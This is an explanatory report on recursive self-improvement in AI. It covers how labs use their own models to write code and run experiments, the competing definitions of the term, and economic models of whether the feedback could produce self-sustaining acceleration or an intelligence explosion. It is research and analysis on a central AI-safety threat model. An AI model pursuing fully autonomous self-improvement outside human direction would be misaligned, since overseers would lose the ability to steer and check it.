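# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems without broad capability gains

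## How AI models are built and measured, and what AI does in that work

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then helps more with the next one. Writers disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. The idea was speculative for decades, but parts of it are now routine at the companies that build the leading models, where AI writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments.

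Forecasts often assume that recursive self-improvement would be general. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own model, Claude, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect systems that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. They may be right, but training AI models differs from most other work because results often come back within hours and success is often a number. A system could get better every month at making training code run faster, or at finding methods that need less computing, without getting better at drafting a contract, diagnosing a patient or running a business. Whether that could continue for long, and whether anyone could tell from the published measures, depends on exactly what developers improve when they improve a model.

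### From text to agent

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text. Knowing grammar, facts, styles of argument and the logic of computer code helps with prediction, and a large enough network learns a good deal of each.

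The result is a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. To make it useful, developers train it further, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of automatic tests for programming, or a known answer for mathematics. A trustworthy grader for legal advice or management is much harder to build, which is one reason to expect ability to grow unevenly across fields. Real training runs are more complicated than these two stages, which is partly why *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list everything that AI research consists of, sorts the work by type rather than by training stage.

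A trained model still only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. For example, when the model writes a command to run a program's tests, the scaffold runs the command, adds any error message to the model's input and lets the model try again. It may also keep notes between sessions, or start more copies of the model to work on parts of the job. A better scaffold can improve what the whole system achieves without changing the model's weights.

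According to Anthropic's records, the amount of code its engineers merged per day held steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy. The models also improved over that period, so the tools that let Claude run code probably explain only part of the rise.

### Compute and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced better models, so researchers use it as the standard for measuring other improvements. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability.

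Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain test score, then finds a method that needs only 10²⁴, tripling efficiency. The developer can reach the same score with less compute, or use the full 3 × 10²⁴ operations to get a model that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ with the old method. Researchers call the 9 × 10²⁴ figure effective compute, which is the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute actually used.

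Nobody knows the rate of improvement with any precision. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave a best guess of around tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to estimate because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took, and few tests stay useful long enough to support a long trend.

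The word "algorithmic" is also somewhat misleading, because much of the gain may come from better data. One route is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute that had gone into the original. (Someone still had to train the teacher first.)

The saving can also differ between small and large models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A human or AI researcher limited to the smaller runs would have greatly underestimated the modern version's advantage at the larger scale.

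An efficiency figure also means little without a specified task. A method that predicts text just as accurately with a third of the compute has tripled efficiency at that task, but it may have improved efficiency at legal reasoning by less, or not at all.

### Loss, benchmarks and combined scores

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can track it throughout a training run. However, it depends on the text they chose for the test, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in skill at a particular job.

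A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, the model receives a real codebase and bug report and must write a change that passes the project's own tests. In two years, models went from scoring in the low single digits to saturating it, meaning that scores came too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one. Benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some of their questions are faulty.

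Researchers combine results from many tests or tasks into one score so that they can keep comparing models after any single test saturates. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the ECI in a November 2026 investigation and found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

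METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, and the model may finish far sooner. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

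Combining tests still leaves out any work that none of them covers. The tasks used to measure the time horizon come largely from software work, and Epoch AI objects that they leave out a lot even as a guide to AI research. Adjusting a small language model, for example, is very different from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

### Who does what in the laboratories

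Epoch AI's list divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The groups depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a set of internal measurements, describes a loop in which a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

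AI has progressed furthest in writing code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026.

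Anthropic is not the only company doing this. According to *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, and Google DeepMind said that one of its models had made its own training more efficient.

AI also runs a growing share of the experiments. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster. It does show how strong the models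 have become at this work when someone has already set the goal and the measure.

AI also does some of the work of keeping experiments running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

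Less is public about data and evaluation, but AI is used in both. Developers have moved from raw web pages towards heavily processed and often synthetic text, which other models generate. They also use models as graders. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another instance of Claude. If both instances miss the same errors, the figure is too high. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, because staff could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

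AI's record with ideas is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed and ran all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result is impressive but has large qualifications. The agents had far more hours, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

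A second Anthropic test comes closer to measuring what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiment is worth running next. The company deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the two choices. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

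People still mostly decide what to pursue. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's six groups, every kind of work had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision can take one line, but OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents need steering on lower-level work too. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

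Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the models, and there are few outside checks. For one of these checks, METR staff spent months investigating with deep access to Anthropic, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. OpenAI calls what it has built so far a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

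## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Whether a "research intern" counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic, whose models do much the same work, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Both statements can be true because the two companies define the term differently. This confusion began with the people who first discussed the idea.

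### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's program

Writers usually trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In the same passage, which Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

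Good's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the machine is broad. Good defines it as better than people at everything, so its skill at designing AI always comes with every other skill. The second is that each better machine can find the next improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in 2010 as the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) includes the thesis in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of formulations from nearly thirty publications. Without the thesis, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine twice as good at design might face design problems ten times as hard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticise Good's inference for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,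 which models the process formally.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues think the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it and may have coined it. He explained the idea most fully in December 2008, during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Yudkowsky's account, recursion happens when someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

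Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one and use its improved memory on the next job. This assumes that an AI can understand and edit the program that does its thinking. Humans have never been able to do that with their own brains, so Yudkowsky refused to count farming or science as recursive self-improvement, even though both made humanity far more productive.

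Yudkowsky compared the effect to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, total earnings grow linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. The total depends on time, y = f(t). If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the rate of growth depends on the total so far, dy/dt = f(y), and at a constant interest rate the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky did not think such simple equations could describe a real self-improving AI. But in the 2008 post he predicted that an AI improving its own program would either stall or improve explosively, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the debate, replied that this is convincing only if nothing anywhere in the process counteracts growth.

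In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either a loop in which each factor encourages the next or accelerating growth, and that many loops do not accelerate. Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and said the word referred to feeding a process's output back into its rate, whatever curve resulted.

Today's language models fit Good's picture better than Yudkowsky's in one respect. They write code and run experiments that help people train a different set of weights, much as Good's machine designs another machine, and they don't normally edit their own weights. However, they lack the breadth of capability that Good assumed.

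### Three current meanings

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, compare current uses of the term in a note for METR. The people they cite all agree that recursive self-improvement involves feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but disagree about how much feedback is required and how much of the work AI must do.

In the loosest use of the term, any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham find this use in statements by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, and on the forum LessWrong. The programmer Simon Willison similarly describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's version, which is also loose, as AI helping to develop more capable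 AI that can contribute to further advances. In this sense, "early signs" of recursive self-improvement is a modest claim, and the coding agents in OpenAI's research teams are enough to support it.

OpenAI also refers to "full RSI", which it says it does not know how to achieve safely. The automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 may not qualify, because Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input rather than none.

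The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets a much higher bar in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and friction does not weaken the process. Whitfill and Cunningham summarise this as feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, say every twelve months. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the interval keeps shrinking, say from twelve months to ten and then to eight. Lambert agrees that models are improving models, but calls the process "lossy" because he expects friction to keep it below that bar.

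Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Their definition specifies who does the work but not how fast it goes. In Ajeya Cotra's milestones for automation, which Cunningham also lists, "adequacy" is the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without any people. The AI systems in a laboratory at that point could build their own successors, and so meet Favaro and Clark's definition, while the laboratory made slower progress than it would with its human staff. Cotra uses "supremacy" for the point at which removing the people would speed up progress.

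The definition also leaves out much that would matter. Favaro and Clark think the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development work, people still choose the directions, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. That would not be recursive self-improvement under their definition. Clark seems to have noticed this gap. In a newsletter the same month, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

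### Four notions that often run together

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and separate four notions instead: feedback loops, R&D automatability, self-sustaining acceleration and intelligence explosion.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have one. Hanson's favourite example in the debate with Yudkowsky was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help itself build better tools. This was a feedback loop, but people did all the inventing. In 1968 the team gave a demonstration that included video conferencing and hypertext, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed.

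R&D automatability means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. The term describes ability, so it can apply while companies still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. It also doesn't guarantee faster progress. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. If each doubling also requires three times as much research as the one before, it takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows down. The first doubling might take 12 months, the second 18 and the third 27.

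Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI is enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Laboratories have been hiring people and buying chips while their models improved, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is driving the acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration also does not require full automation, since a fixed number of people could keep doing some essential part of the work if better AI raised their productivity fast enough. Automatability and acceleration can each occur without the other, so they are not successive stages.

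Cunningham and colleagues count growth as an intelligence explosion only if capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. This criterion is stricter than anything Good wrote, and it is more a property of an equation than a forecast. Yudkowsky illustrates such growth in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by imagining chip engineers who are software running on the chips they design. Computing speed doubles after 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. The total time never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings follow. As Yudkowsky says, physical limits would stop the doublings.

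Progress can accelerate forever without capabilities ever becoming infinite. For example, if the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. Each doubling is faster than the one before, but the total time has no upper limit, so capabilities are finite on every date. Acceleration can also stop when it reaches some limit. A forecaster could therefore expect a large and dangerous acceleration and still reject an intelligence explosion in the sense of capabilities becoming infinite by some date.

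### Hard cases

The three current meanings come apart most clearly in borderline cases. The table gives a verdict for each, with reasons below.

| Case | Any feedback | Faster-than-exponential growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler compiles itself | Yes, but only briefly | No | No |
| An agent rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay fixed | Yes, if the new scaffold helps with later rewrites | Only if the gains keep coming faster | Only if the new scaffold counts as a successor |
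| A model writes faster chip code for training its successor | Yes | Not for long | No |
| AI writes most of a laboratory's code and people choose the experiments | Yes | Possibly | No |

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can execute, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run faster. When an optimising compiler compiles its own source code, it produces a faster version of itself. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky says such a compiler gets one boost, perhaps 50%, and never improves again, because the new version does the same job as the old one in less time. The compiler has not designed anything, so the faster version is not a successor in Favaro and Clark's sense.

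A compiler that speeds itself up might use the extra speed to search for further savings. If the first pass made it 10% faster, the second another 1% and the third another 0.1%, each improvement would help find the next, but the total gain would still stop at about 11%. A weakness of the loosest definition, which counts any feedback at all, is that it puts this compiler (if a compiler counts as AI) in the same category as a runaway superintelligence.

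The agent with fixed weights is harder to classify. It might rewrite its own prompts, improve how it keeps notes, or add a tool for checking its work. If those changes also make it better at the next rewrite, the process has feedback. No person needs to take part, so whether it counts under the full-automation criterion depends on what "successor" means. A developer who thinks of the whole agent as the product would probably say it counts, while one who thinks of the trained model as the product would say it doesn't.

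Yudkowsky's 2008 distinctions suggest that an agent that changes its prompt but not its weights does not count as recursively self-improving. They separate the algorithms an agent thinks with from its knowledge about how to think, such as scientific method. A new prompt resembles a better method, while the weights, which contain most of the thinking algorithms, stay the same. The fixed weights may also limit how far the agent can improve, although that limit cannot be inferred from the definition.

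Whether faster chip code counts as recursive self-improvement depends on what the laboratory does with the savings. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Suppose Claude doubles the speed of the kernels that train the next Claude. If Anthropic only trains the same model in half the time, the next model costs less to train but is no better at writing kernels, and the loop is broken. To close the loop, Anthropic has to put the saved compute into a more capable model, or into experiments that lead to one, just as Yudkowsky's bondholder has to reinvest the interest to get compound growth.

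Even with full reinvestment, improving kernels alone cannot sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that if kernels already use a chip at 50% of its potential, better kernels can at most double its performance. People also still do the rest of the work of building the successor, so this case falls well short of full automation.

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. The process has feedback but is not fully automated. A researcher named Yang says in Der Spiegel (2026) that this is not genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because people still decide which code the AI should improve. Yang thinks a system that really improved itself would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the rest.

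Determining whether growth in such a laboratory is faster than exponential requires measuring it, not just knowing who chooses the experiments. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested a useful test of a loop's strength: change the output and see how much the rate of progress changes. A reader had argued that chipmaking was already recursive, since engineers design computers on computers. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had only machines from 1998, and guessed that computing power would double every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. Another reader replied that nobody could even simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine, but neither side had data from Intel.

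The equivalent for Anthropic would be to take Claude away. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a doubling would be a far stronger loop than Yudkowsky's guess for Intel. But the poll measured output, and a laboratory can write four times as much code and run four times as many experiments without its models improving four times as fast. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger.

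### Is there a "self"?

Another problem with the term is that nothing in these cases is plainly improving *itself*. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Today's AI agents are many copies of one trained model, each working on tasks that something else can grade automatically. Salvaggio argues that every improvement needs a signal of what counts as better, and that a model cannot yet supply equally good signals for every part of its own design. A loop that takes in nothing new would repeat and distort what it already has.

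Companies use the word "itself" loosely. GPT-5.3-Codex helped build "itself" in the sense that OpenAI's team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, as Futurism's *Creation Myth* explains. Those early versions had different weights from the one OpenAI released. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, usefully distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from "hard RSI", in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps the same memories and goals. Nearly all the current evidence is for something short of even easy RSI.

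Recursive improvement does not require a single entity that improves itself. If one model speeds up the work on the next, and the next speeds it up more, progress can compound even if the two models have nothing in common. The loop can run through a series of models, or through a whole laboratory, including its staff and chips. Neither Good's argument nor Cunningham and colleagues' equations depend on a single improving entity. The equations require only that greater capabilities today lead to faster improvement in algorithms.

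This reply also makes a laboratory's new recruits and new chips look like self-improvement, because it treats the whole laboratory as the thing that is improving. If the laboratory paid for the chips by selling its models, they arguably are self-improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues have a version of their model in which output finances more compute. Anyone who claims that AI is driving the acceleration therefore has to say what they are holding fixed.

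Salvaggio's point about signals survives the reply, because a laboratory needs them too, and good automatic graders exist for only some kinds of work.

### Usage from here on

In this report, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps more. The new AI may be more capable only at AI research. The process can involve a series of models and the people who build them, but it has to repeat, so a compiler that speeds itself up once does not qualify. Full automation means that AI makes its successor without human researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed.

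## When self-improvement sustains itself and when it slows

Feedback from one AI system to the next may be too weak to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong that feedback has to be. They start with a model in which people do all the research, then add AI.

### Research by people alone

The economist Charles Jones published the starting model in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks algorithmic efficiency, which accumulates over time. For example, the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. How fast efficiency grows depends on the amount of research labour and the efficiency researchers have already reached. Past discoveries can speed up growth by providing better tools or slow it by using up the easy ideas.

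An elasticity measures the strength of such an effect as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here the output is the efficiency that researchers add each month, and the input is the efficiency they already have. Cunningham and colleagues call this the self-feedback loop.

Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff initially improves efficiency by 2% a month, and efficiency eventually quadruples. If the elasticity is 0.5, the staff now add twice as much efficiency per month as they did at the start, since 4^0.5 is 2. But the base is four times as large, so monthly growth has fallen to 1%. If the elasticity is 1, the monthly additions have also quadrupled, and growth is still 2%. If it is 1.5, the additions are eight times as large, and growth has risen to 4%.

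The model has three regimes. Below 1, growth slows, though efficiency keeps rising. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, but that would take an unlikely coincidence. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that growth keeps speeding up without new staff.

Estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors are well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when self-feedback is the only feedback loop.

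### Adding AI to the research staff

The baseline model of recursive self-improvement adds AI capability to human labour as an input to improving algorithmic efficiency. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, though compute stays fixed for now. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core loop, in which better algorithms make a more capable AI model, which helps find better algorithms.

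To get the strength of the core loop, multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more efficiency brings 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability brings 0.5% more discovery. Then 1% more efficiency brings 0.4% more discovery by this route. Self-feedback operates at the same time, so its elasticity is added to that of the core loop. Progress accelerates by itself if

self-feedback + (response of discovery to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

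If the core loop and self-feedback are each 0.4, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability brings 0.8% more discovery, the core loop rises to 0.64. The total rises to 1.04, which is just enough for self-sustaining acceleration even though neither loop exceeds 1 alone.

The condition describes the elasticities at one moment. If one of them falls later, an acceleration that has already begun can end.

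### What the available numbers give

Nobody has good measurements of all these elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI agents and the compute used for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. After some algebra, the condition becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

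The return to research is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency tripled each year. Staff and chips also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each extra point as the same proportional gain. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm) was associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes this elasticity about 6.5. Tripling efficiency would then add about seven points.

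They had almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would need to be. It would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

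The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had no effect on research productivity then, and Anthropic's staff are right that it now makes them four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.59, or 0.56 without the rounding, which is below the threshold of 1. Tripling efficiency would then raise research effort about 1.9-fold, but with a return of 1, the laboratory would need three times the effort to triple efficiency again in the same time.

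This result is much less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. A different estimate of the return to research could reverse it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, while effort only triples, the return is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But effort may have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the return would be back at 1. Outsiders can't tell how fast effort has grown, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

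The 9% is probably too high as a measure of the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate. That estimate also covers only human work, which is one input to research among several. By one estimate, researchers' salaries were about a third of model development costs. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort by only about 59%, and the loop strength falls to about 0.19.

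But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is some evidence that the loop was too weak on average to sustain itself from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it is poor evidence about the newest models. The nine economists don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

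### Where the loop could get stuck

Two inputs are complements if adding more of one helps little without more of the other. When a complement to AI is scarce, each gain in capability helps research less than the one before, and the self-improvement loop weakens.

Reliance on human judgement may slow self-improvement, because people still make most of the important choices about what to try. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects this to continue even after AI can do every well-specified task, because people will still do the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

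Experiments need compute too. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If testing an idea takes a large cluster a week, generating ten times as many ideas may only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

AI agents run on inference compute, the chips that operate a trained model. AI can make inference more efficient, so that the same chips run more agents, which do more research. This second loop could push the total above 1 when the core loop is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that it adds much at present. In an experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns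 on spending on human labour diminished much more slowly.

Data could limit how much capability AI gains from better algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress, such as filtering web text before pretraining, looks like a one-time gain. However, AI may produce more of the tasks and environments for reinforcement learning, and some researchers think that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data. Many forecasts don't consider this possible limit. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the scenario AI 2027 assumes that a fully automated research pipeline is enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

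Lastly, some algorithms help only with a lot of training compute. One group of researchers estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 while compute stays at 10 leaves capability at 100. But the economists add that researchers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they kept getting larger clusters. If their compute stopped growing, they or their AI agents could look for methods that suit small training runs, as academics already do.

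Compute doesn't have to stay fixed either. Revenue from better models can pay for more chips, which adds further feedback loops. But building data centres is slower than writing code, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Much of the debate about bottlenecks is over whether a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. These researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from a small run what now takes a large one.

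*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this using the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, adding AI researchers can keep raising research effort on the same chips. An explosion then requires the return to research to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. The core loop then dies out, and only self-feedback above 1 could cause an explosion. But with self-feedback that strong, a constant number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

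One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labor, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

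Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models rather than a given amount of compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data give an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

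The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing one could distort both results. The second result is more vulnerable because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe what a company does when it can run more of them.

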